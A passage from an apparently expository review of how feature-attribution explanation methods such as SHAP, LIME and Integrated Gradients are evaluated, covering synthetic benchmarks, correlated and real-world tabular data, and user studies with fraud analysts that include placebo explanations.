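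The ground-truth scores that *OpenXAI* reports don't use the cluster rules anyway. They compare explanations with the coefficients of the logistic regression. This removes the mismatch between rule and model, but the result is close to a foregone conclusion for some methods. On the synthetic data, the share of top-ranked features that a method had in common with the coefficients, averaged over lists of every length, was:

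| Method | Agreement with coefficients |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.822 |
| Gradient × input | 0.555 |
| SHAP | 0.544 |
| Random numbers | 0.155 |

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. In a logistic regression, it equals the coefficient times a positive number that is the same for every feature, so it ranks the features in the same order as the coefficients. SHAP measures how much a feature moved the output in a particular case. In the invented fraud model of the first section, the coefficient for the amount is the same for every payment, but the amount contributes nothing to the score of a payment of average size. SHAP can therefore measure contributions correctly and still score low on a benchmark that compares its values with the coefficients.

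*OpenXAI* also raises the objection about mismatched models against XAI-Bench. The objection hardly applies to the Shapley scores, because Liu and colleagues calculate the true values from the trained model's outputs, so the values describe the model regardless of what it has learned. The remaining dispute is over how to treat correlated features.

### Building the model by hand

For most of their tests on tabular data, Lee and colleagues set the weights of a small neural network themselves, instead of training it, so that it follows a chosen rule exactly. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, as a unit test checks one function of a program. One network adds up its features with fixed weights. In another, the weight of a numerical feature depends on a yes-or-no feature, as when salary matters more to a credit score for younger applicants than for older ones. Others follow logical rules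 such as "A or B".

In one test, one feature can cancel the effect of another. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical model that treats a normal temperature as a good sign unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the case, did badly on this test. When the cancelling feature is active, it pushes a unit in the network to zero, where the gradient is also zero, so neither feature gets credit even though both matter.

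For comparison, Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions for some of the tests, so lower numbers are better. Input × gradient is the same method as gradient × input above. Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP both approximate Shapley values.

| Behaviour | Method | Handcrafted network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
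| Weighted sum | Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Interaction | Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Interaction | Shapley sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Cancellation | Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Cancellation | Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Cancellation | Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| "A or B" | Input × gradient | 3.287 | 0.066 |

Every method did well on the weighted sum. Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP estimate the same values, so the large gap between them on cancellation probably reflects the quality of their approximations.

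The tests also exposed a fault in Captum, a popular library of explanation methods. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they don't affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this test, while several other methods had none. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and when they corrected this, the error fell to zero. A user could hardly have found the fault by looking at explanations of fraud scores.

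We know what a handcrafted network computes, but we still need a convention for dividing the credit among its features. Lee and colleagues derive most of their ground truth by setting features to a baseline, usually zero. Suppose a network multiplies a number x by 3 if a switch is on and by 1 if it is off. With x = 2 and the switch on, the output is 6. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 6, and turning the switch off lowers it by 4, so the two changes add up to 10, more than the output itself. Shapley values avoid this by averaging each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be changed, which gives x a contribution of 4 and the switch a contribution of 2. Some of Shapley sampling's error on the interaction test may come from a similar difference in how credit is divided, rather than from a mistake about what the network computes.

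### Changing the input of a trained model

Another reply to the objection is to keep the trained model and find the ground truth by experiment. FunnyBirds, an image benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, consists of artificial birds with interchangeable parts, such as beaks, wings and tails. The combination of parts determines the class. To find out how much the model relied on the beak, the experimenter deletes the beak from the picture, fills in the background behind it and records the change in the model's output:

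$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j),$$

where $S_j$ is the part and $x\setminus S_j$ is the picture without it. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not a strange new input for the model. With an ordinary photograph, an experimenter would have to guess what was behind the beak, and the model might react to the repair.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extended this approach in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and converted each outline into a time series by recording the distance from the centre at each point along the edge. Removing a wing from the picture then changes a stretch of the series. For tables, they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and measured each feature's importance by lowering it by one step.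 They evaluated nine explanation methods across the three kinds of data and reported significant limitations.

A useful feature of this approach is that it works even with a poor model. The time-series model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.63, but even a wrong prediction changes by a definite amount when a wing disappears. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explicitly define importance as what influences the model rather than what determines the label, even if the model relies on a spurious pattern, so the parcel model's box counts as important.

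The experimenter still has to choose the change, and the choice can matter a great deal. In the test on tables, the label is positive when

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6.$$

If all three features are at their maximum of 1, the sum is 0.875. Lowering any one of them to 0.99 changes the sum by less than 0.0001, so a model that has learned the rule will give almost the same output. Judged by such small changes, none of the features matters. But if x₁ drops to 0, the sum falls to 0.375 and the label changes, which doesn't happen when either of the other features drops to 0. A method that reports x₁ as the main reason for the prediction would therefore be right only if importance is judged by large changes.

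Deleting one part at a time has a related weakness. If the model can recognise a bird from either its beak or its tail, deleting only one of them makes no difference. Both parts then get zero importance, although the model would fail if both were deleted.

### What follows from a failure or a pass

A failure counts against an explanation method only if the model behaves as the ground truth implies and the method is meant to measure the same kind of importance. Lee and colleagues' cancellation test meets the first condition by construction. It also meets the second for anyone who expects an attribution to show that two features offset each other. One such failure is enough to refute the claim that a method always finds the features that matter to a model.

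Results on a handcrafted network are not enough to predict how often a method will fail on a more complicated model. The error of Integrated Gradients on cancellation was about three times as large on the handcrafted network as on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so that fewer of the slopes are exactly zero. The gap between the two networks was much larger for input × gradient on the "A or B" rule. A handcrafted network can carry out a rule in a way that is unusually hard for a particular method to explain, and a trained network with the same outputs may be easier.

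Other failures are more likely to carry over to real data. The fault in Captum affected any user who applied that version of DeepLIFT to predicted probabilities, whatever the data. SHAP's method also assumes that features are independent, and XAI-Bench shows that SHAP's estimates get worse when features are not independent. In a fraud system with 111 features, many are likely to be correlated, so there is good reason to expect the same problem, though not an error of the same size.

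A pass provides weaker evidence. It shows that the method can recover a known answer under the test's conditions, which usually include far fewer features than a working system has and may leave out what makes real data hard. *OpenXAI* makes features independent within each cluster so that a good model has to follow the rule, but most methods in XAI-Bench did best when features were independent. Adding correlations makes the data more realistic, but then people can disagree about which features deserve the credit.

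Synthetic benchmarks are most useful for finding faults early and showing which circumstances cause them. Liu and colleagues recommend using their library to refine a method before testing it with people on real data. These benchmarks' scores don't measure whether an explanation helps anyone do a job.

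## What changes when the data come from a working system?

Two public collections of industrial data show how much the usual benchmark tables differ from the data a working system receives. For *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets that researchers use to compare predictive models, then assembled eight of their own. Four came from data-science competitions and four from the production systems of a large technology company, where models estimate, for example, how long a restaurant will take to cook an order. The median number of features is between 10 and 23 in the older collections and 261 in TabReD, whose dataset on car journey times has 1,026. However, TabReD gives little information about what its columns mean, so it would not suit a test in which people read the explanations.

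The other collection is the Bank Account Fraud suite, from *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022). It is based on online applications to a large bank. Fraudsters apply in a stolen or invented name, use up the credit line and leave the bank with the loss. The suite has six datasets of a million applications each, spread over eight months. The rows are synthetic. To protect the applicants, the researchers added noise to the real records, trained a generative network on them and published the network's output.

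Neither collection includes a test of explanation methods. Rubachev and colleagues compared predictive models, and Jesus, Pombal and colleagues examined accuracy and fairness. Other researchers have measured how correlation and limited computing time affect explanations. The way the methods calculate explanations implies that missing values, incomplete labels, rare cases and change over time also affect them, but neither collection shows by how much.

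### Correlated columns

Engineers often create correlated columns on purpose. A fraud system may count a card's payments over the past hour, day and week, and the three counts tend to rise together. Rubachev and colleagues found more complex correlations in their datasets than in all but one dataset from an earlier benchmark. The bank data probably lost some of this complexity before publication. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues took the 43 features that their best models relied on most and cut them to 30 by hand, partly to remove redundant ones. This made the data easier to imitate and safer to publish, but less suitable for testing explanations, because redundant columns are a major source of difficulty.

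Suppose a model's output is simply x₁, and the data contain a second feature, x₂, that the model ignores. Both features follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r. Marginal Shapley values fill in an unknown feature with values from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are. Conditional Shapley values fill it in only with values that fit the known features. The expected outputs are:

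| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | r·x₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

The only difference is in the third row, where x₂ gives a hint about x₁. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known, the marginal values are x₁ for the first feature and 0 for the second. The conditional values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12(x_1-rx_2)=x_1-\tfrac{rx_2}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12rx_2+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=\tfrac{rx_2}{2}.$$

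When x₁ = x₂ = 2 and the correlation r between the features is 0, the marginal and conditional calculations both give 2 and 0. If r = 0.9, the marginal values stay the same, but the conditional values become 1.1 and 0.9. A benchmark with independent features can't reveal this difference because r = 0. In a fraud system, the choice of calculation determines whether the explanation an analyst sees may include a feature that the model never uses.

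According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), researchers once regarded the marginal calculation as a relatively easy approximation to the conditional one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argued that each is right for a different purpose. Marginal values are the "true to the model" version from the previous section, and conditional values are the "true to the data" version, crediting a feature for the information it carries.

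Chen and colleagues illustrated the difference between marginal and conditional Shapley values with survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). BMI had a marginal value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, which reduced the credit given to the other features. They see a use for conditional values when a lender removes a sensitive characteristic from a model, because these values can show that the model still depends on it indirectly through other columns. For an engineer looking for a fault, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends using marginal values to find out whether a model uses BMI or weight.

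In another test, Chen and colleagues predicted defaults on loans from the online lender LendingClub. For each applicant, they reset the highest-ranked features to their averages one after another, and the predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly how much the prediction falls when the feature is reset to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others, but someone who borrows less will usually have a lower debt-to-income ratio too.

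Chen and colleagues tested conditional values on real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, using an invented drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. With a lasso regression, which tends to select a few features from each group of correlated ones, conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. But when they switched to an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, marginal values also spread credit among those genes. A researcher can therefore get some of the benefit of conditional values by choosing a different model.

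Marginal values have their own weakness, since they require the model's output for combinations that hardly ever occur. In the example with r = 0.9, cases with x₂ = 2 typically have x₁ close to 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The marginal calculation also pairs x₂ = 2 with values such as x₁ = −1, more than six standard deviations away. In a fraud system, it may combine five payments in the past hour with none in the past day. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows how such combinations force a model to extrapolate into regions with little or no training data. This is harmless if the output is simply x₁, but a complicated model may behave erratically there, and the explanation will include that behaviour.

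### Many columns and little time

Correlated columns cause another problem when a system shows only the highest-ranked features. Suppose a card's payment counts for the past hour, day and week each add 30 points to its fraud score, and a new shipping address adds 40. The address ranks first, although the card's recent activity accounts for 90 points. If ten such counts shared the 90 points equally, each would get 9, and card activity might not appear among the top six features. Scoring the attributions against a ground truth would not detect this, because every attribution is correct.

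With hundreds of columns, software typically has to sample subsets of the features, and correlation makes the sampling less reliable. In the example, the conditional contribution of x₂ is 1.8 if x₂ becomes known first and 0 if it becomes known second, so the correct value of 0.9 is the average of two very different numbers. If r = 0, the contribution is 0 in either order, so one order is enough. Chen and colleagues observed the same effect in a simulation with three features, where their estimates were exact immediately when the features were independent and took longer to settle as the correlation increased.

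A production system may have only milliseconds to produce an explanation. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, met this limit by training a model to predict the Shapley values for a case in one step. They did this for eight definitions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in unknown features. They then compared the results with slower, more thorough estimates. For four of the definitions, the table shows how often the fast and slow versions agreed on the most important feature.

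| Definition | What replaces an unknown feature | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 90% |
| Marginal | Values from the whole dataset | 80% |
| Conditional | Values that fit the known features | 63% |
| Counterfactual | Values from altered cases with a different output | 53% |

With conditional values, the fast version put a different feature first in more than a third of cases. These figures are averages over several datasets, including data from a real fraud system and public tables such as Adult and HELOC, so they don't show whether the fraud data were harder. But the definition does affect how much accuracy a system loses by working quickly, and this effect won't appear in a benchmark that gives every method as much time as it needs.

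### Missing values and missing labels

Real records have gaps that software has to fill. Rubachev and colleagues used the column's average. In a linear model, the marginal value of a filled gap is then always zero, even if the gap itself is a warning sign. Codes for missing data, such as the −9 in HELOC, can instead produce a large attribution. Suppose a credit model lowers an applicant's risk score by 2 points for every month since the last missed payment, and the average is 20 months. An applicant with no record gets 0 points if the software fills in the average, but 2 × 29 = 58 points of extra risk if the model treats −9 as a number of months. Both attributions describe the model's calculation correctly, so a test of faithfulness would not detect the mistake in the data preparation.

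Labels can be missing too. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have committed fraud, so the bank data contain only accepted applicants. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues say that the screening was minimal, with basic checks such as a minimum age of 18. Stricter screening could distort the explanations. Suppose a bank accepted applicants with anonymous email addresses only if they had excellent records. Nearly all of those it accepted would be honest, so a model trained on the bank's data may treat an anonymous address as a sign of honesty. A faithful explanation would then list the address as a reason to accept the applicant.

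Fraud labels also arrive late. As Amarasinghe and colleagues explain, when a fraudulent payment goes through, the cardholder disputes the charge. Until then, the payment looks legitimate in the retailer's records. If the retailer retrains its model too soon, the model may learn that the newest type of fraud is safe, and faithful explanations will reflect that error. Scores that depend on labels, such as the loss of accuracy after removing a feature, will also count some of the model's correct warnings as errors.

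### Rare cases

The share of fraudulent applications in the bank data varies from 0.85% to 1.5% between months. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) uses account applications with a similar fraud rate and points out that a model that classified every application as honest would be almost 99% accurate. This is a problem for tests that remove the features an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure the fall in accuracy. If 1% of cases are fraudulent, accuracy will hardly fall below 99%, however important the removed features were. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues instead measured the share of fraud a model caught while wrongly flagging 5% of honest applicants. A test of explanations could use the same measure.

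Averaging a score over all cases can also hide poor performance on rare ones. Suppose a method's faithfulness score is 0.9 for honest applications and 0.3 for fraudulent ones. If half the applications are fraudulent, the average is 0.6, which would look suspicious. If only 1% are fraudulent, the average is 0.894, although the method does badly on the cases that matter most to the bank. A low fraud rate may also change how analysts make decisions, which only an experiment with analysts can show.

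### Change over time

Fraudsters change their behaviour to avoid detection, so a feature that once identified them can become useless. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues built this into one version of the bank data by adding two columns that help to identify fraud in the first six months but not afterwards. Models trained on those six months did much worse on the last two. If such a model relies on the two columns, a faithful explanation will still list them after they have lost their connection with fraud.

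Benchmarks usually mix old and new cases at random, which hides this problem. Rubachev and colleagues found 53 datasets in the older collections whose data might change over time, but only 15 had the dates needed to test a model on later cases. In their own datasets, the ranking of predictive models depended on whether the test cases were chosen at random or came after the training cases. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a smaller lead when tested on later cases. The ranking of explanation methods might change in the same way, but TabReD does not test this.

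Companies also retrain their models, which can change the explanations abruptly when features are correlated. Suppose the model in the earlier example outputs x₁ this month and x₂ next month. With a correlation of 0.9, the two versions give similar outputs for most cases, and both give 2 when x₁ = x₂ = 2. But the marginal values for that case switch from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2, while the conditional values only change from 1.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 1.1. The marginal values correctly show that the model now uses a different column, but an analyst might mistake the switch for a fault.

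### Disagreement between methods

Users of explanation methods had noticed before 2022 that the methods often gave different reasons for the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Almost all thought the attributions themselves were not comparable between methods. They instead checked whether the methods listed the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

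Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into scores and applied them to four gradient-based methods, LIME and a version of SHAP. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on a version of COMPAS with seven. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features allow more disagreement. This is partly because a smaller share of positions match by chance. Two random rankings of any length have one feature in the same position on average, which is 14% of the positions with seven features but 5% with 20. For the fraud model's 111 features, two random lists of six would share about a third of a feature on average.

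Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, a smoothed version of it, and gradient × input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients. But the plain gradient and gradient × input disagreed strongly, as one would expect, because the first measures a slope and the second a contribution. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since two methods may share a mistaken assumption, such as that the features are independent.

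Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for a model trained on COMPAS. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Although Krishna and colleagues describe their datasets as real-world, the two tabular ones are public benchmarks. Their interviews show that disagreement between explanations is common in companies, but their scores don't show how severe it is on a company's own data.

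### Do rankings on synthetic data hold on real data?

Anyone who chooses an explanation method because it did well on a synthetic benchmark assumes it will also do well on real data. Direct tests of this assumption seem rare. Two recent studies ran the same methods on both kinds of data, but they also changed other conditions.

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on 24 synthetic datasets and four public ones (Adult, German Credit and two medical tables). The synthetic datasets had only two features. LIME and a similar method called local surrogates gave too much credit to unimportant features, and no method matched the ground truth on average.

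That ground truth is questionable. In half of the synthetic datasets, the label depends only on x₁ apart from noise, but Ayad and colleagues set the correct importance of x₂ according to its correlation with x₁. When the correlation was 0.9 and there was no noise, they set it at 0.9, although the decision tree trained on those data did not use x₂. The marginal Shapley value of x₂ would correctly be zero and would fail the test. In eight datasets, some of them in this half, each label had a 50% chance of being inverted, so there was nothing for a model to learn.

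Since the public tables have no ground truth, Ayad and colleagues compared the methods there by other scores. One was stability, which measures how similar the explanations are for similar cases and which they also reported for the synthetic data. Local surrogates had the lowest stability value of the six methods on the synthetic data and the highest on one of the medical tables. The paper is inconsistent about whether low values are good, but either way the method moved from one end of the ranking to the other. The use of real data may not be the reason, because the public tables also had between 11 and 35 features instead of two, and the models were tuned random forests instead of trees with at most two levels.

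Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared a new method with four established ones. The new method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies the gradient by the input, but first filters the gradient to emphasise directions in which the model's output varies strongly across the training data. Katakam's three synthetic datasets each had 20 features, of which five or six determined the label. The real data were Adult and a public table of credit-card defaults. The methods ranked as follows, with 1 the best:

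| Method | Linear rule | Sparse non-linear rule | Interactions | Adult | Credit-card default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| SHAP | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| LIME | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Input × gradient | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The new method ranked first on every synthetic dataset but last on Adult, while LIME ranked last on two synthetic datasets but first on credit-card defaults. However, the scoring also changed. Katakam compared each case's feature ranking with the ground truth on synthetic data, but on real data averaged the attributions over all cases, replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages and retrained the model. A method can explain individual cases well without producing the best overall ranking.

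The scores on real data were also nearly tied. Katakam plotted accuracy as the share of removed features rose from 0 to 50% and measured the area under the curve, so a smaller area was better. On Adult, the areas ranged from 0.3940 to 0.4005. The original model was 81.5% accurate, so the area would have been 0.4075 if removing features had made no difference. Even with the best method, accuracy averaged only 2.7 percentage points below the original. One likely reason is that Katakam split categories such as occupation into separate yes-or-no columns, making 104 columns in all, and a model can often infer a removed column from the others. Katakam concludes that all five methods found comparably important features, but the near tie could also mean that the test was too insensitive to tell them apart. Comparing the scores with that of a random ranking would help to decide, but Katakam doesn't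 report one.

The new method's lead on synthetic data is uncertain as well. Katakam added noise when generating the labels, but the networks for the two non-linear datasets still reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they must have learned something besides the rule. They may have used the irrelevant features to fit the noise. The ground truth assigns those features no importance, so a method that filters out small influences scores better even if the influences are real. On the sparse dataset, SHAP assigned 41% of its attribution to irrelevant features and AGOP-IxG assigned 24%. Some of the attribution that Katakam counts as SHAP's error may accurately describe the network.

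A better test would keep the models and scores the same and change only the data. Chen and colleagues' gene experiment suggests one way to do this, by combining real measurements with invented labels. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, likewise modified existing datasets so they would know which features a model had to use. A researcher could take a company's real columns, generate labels from a known rule and rank the explanation methods. They could then shuffle each column separately, generate new labels from the same rule and repeat the test. Shuffling would remove the correlations between columns but keep the number of features and the values in each column. If the ranking changed, the loss of those correlations would be the likely cause.

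## What happened when a fraud-detection study was made more realistic?

Two experiments at the online retailer described in the first section tested whether explanations help fraud analysts. Jesus and colleagues published the first in 2021. Amarasinghe and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, then redesigned it to match the analysts' daily work and published the results as a preprint in 2022 and a conference paper in 2024. In both experiments, the same three professional analysts reviewed payments scored by the same model and saw explanations from the same three methods. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion "drastically different" from the earlier one. That description fits the effect of the model's score better than the effect of the explanations.

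### The first experiment

The analysts reviewed real payments, half of them fraudulent, and could only approve or decline each one. At first they saw just the payment details. Next they also saw the model's score, and finally a list of features from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Mean time |
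|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

Seeing the model's score made the analysts a quarter faster but lowered their accuracy to barely above 50%. Both changes were statistically significant at the study's 10% threshold. With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points higher than with the score alone, but still lower than with no help from the model. None of these gains was significant. Jesus and colleagues had chosen 300 payments per method to detect a 15-point difference, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of half that size.

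Accuracy was low in every arm partly because the analysts approved most payments. When they saw only the score, they approved about 77%, although half of all the payments were fraudulent. Even if every payment they declined had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been only 73%. They were probably used to a much lower fraud rate.

### What the second experiment changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the fraud rate to 15%, the true rate among reviewed payments. They also let the analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and measured decisions by the money they cost the retailer. Each arm now had 500 payments, none of which the analyst had seen before. Two new arms showed meaningless explanations. After every decision, the analysts rated their confidence and the quality of the information, whereas in the first experiment they had answered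 questions only about the explanations. The researchers also interviewed the analysts at the end.

These changes brought the study close to the requirements for a realistic test listed in the first section. But three analysts were too few to split between arms, so the researchers assigned payments to arms at random and had all three analysts go through the arms in sequence. The analysts first saw only the details, then the score, and then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the meaningless ones.

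### Counting errors in money

The new measure, Percent Dollar Regret, is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\sum_{\text{declined legitimate}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{\text{approved fraud}}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of payment $i$, and λ is the value of the customer's future purchases as a multiple of that payment. If an analyst declines a legitimate payment, the retailer loses the sale with probability β and loses the customer with probability δ. Approving a fraud costs α times the payment, to account for the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. Correct decisions cost nothing, and the researchers assumed that a senior analyst always decides an escalated payment correctly.

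The study uses λ = 3, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. For each dollar of a legitimate payment, the retailer can therefore earn 1 + 3 = 4 dollars, and wrongly rejecting the payment costs it 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 dollars on average. Each dollar of approved fraud costs it 3 dollars.

Suppose an analyst reviews nine legitimate payments and one fraudulent one, each for $100. The possible revenue is 9 × $400 = $3,600. Declining one legitimate payment costs $80, so the regret is 80/3,600, or about 2.2%. Approving the fraudulent payment costs $300, so the regret is about 8.3%. If the fraudulent payment were for $1,000, approving it would give a regret of 83%. The analyst's accuracy is 90% in all three cases.

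The preprint and the conference version both give α as −3. With a negative α, the formula would lower the regret when an analyst approves a fraud. This appears to be a slip in notation, since the reported results fit α = 3. If all payments had the same value, the analysts' error rates with the score alone would give a regret of 9.1% with α = 3 and −4.3% with α = −3. The reported regret is 8.9%.

### Results of the second experiment

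| What the analysts saw | Regret | Mean time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
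| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but regret fell by only 0.6 points, which was not significant. Almost all of the improvement came from declining fewer legitimate payments, which is the less costly kind of mistake, while the share of fraud caught barely changed. Approving every payment would have been correct 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than analysts reached in any arm of the experiment.

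The explanations did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or any other measure of correct decisions compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by 16 and 14 seconds respectively.

These times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment, to account for the senior analyst's work. The penalty adds 0.059 × 600 = 35 seconds to the average with the details only, and 13 seconds with the score. Without it, the averages are 44 and 38 seconds, so the score saved time mostly by reducing escalations rather than by speeding up reviews. But about 10 seconds of the slowdown from explanations remains without the penalty, for both SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

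The experiment itself may have caused part of the slowdown. In the interviews, one analyst described reading the explanations carefully and double-checking them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts checked values in the explanations that they would not have had time to check at work. Another analyst stopped using explanations that did not make sense, and reviewed payments faster as a result.

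The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with explanations. They gave their confidence the top rating for 12% of decisions with the details only, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases over the score alone were significant for TreeInterpreter and LIME. Yet the analysts did not escalate significantly fewer payments. In a 2026 fraud-review study with 37 participants, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that explanations increased confidence without improving decisions.

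### Placebo explanations

Simply seeing an explanation may make people pause or trust the system more, whatever its content. To separate this effect from that of the content, researchers can give some participants an explanation with no useful information, just as some patients in a drug trial get a sugar pill.

The idea comes from social psychology. In *The mindlessness of ostensibly thoughtful action* (1978), Chanowitz, Langer and Blank used field experiments to test whether people respond to requests without paying attention to their meaning. Later researchers concluded from this work that people are more likely to comply when they hear a reason, even one that conveys no information. Eiband, Buschek and Krémer applied this idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food with a real explanation,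 an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones.

Such controls are uncommon. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports a search of a large computing library that found 27 publications on placebo effects in user studies. Only four compared a sham system or treatment with a working one.

Amarasinghe and colleagues used two placebos, both in the same format as the real explanations. One listed features picked at random from those the model uses. The other listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment time, the last two digits of the IP address, or whether the amount contained a 4. The software randomly presented each of these unrelated facts as a reason for or against suspicion.

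Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% with the real explanation methods, so there is no sign that the content of the real explanations led to better decisions.

The analysts did notice the difference between real and placebo explanations. They were less confident with the placebos, and they rated the quality of the available information lower than in the arm with only the details, even though the placebo arm included the same details plus the score. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, where people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. The analysts' ratings could distinguish sensible explanations from nonsense, but could not show whether sensible explanations improved their work.

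Including penalties, the average time per payment was 11 seconds longer with SHAP than with random features. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos. However, the analysts escalated 3.2% of payments with SHAP and 1.2% with random features, and the ten-minute penalty for each escalation added 12 seconds more to the SHAP average. Without the penalty, they spent about as long on a payment with random features as on one with SHAP, so the times provide little evidence that they had stopped reading the explanations.

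### How strong is the null result?

Failing to find an improvement is different from showing that there is none. The number of decisions needed per arm to detect a change in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is approximately

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If accuracy is 82% with the score and would be 85% with an explanation, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.275/0.0009, or about 2,400 payments per arm. With 500 per arm, an experiment can reliably detect a gain of about 7 points from a starting accuracy of 76.6%, or about 6 points from 82.2%. Amarasinghe and colleagues accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm instead of 5%, which lowers the 2,400 to about 1,900.

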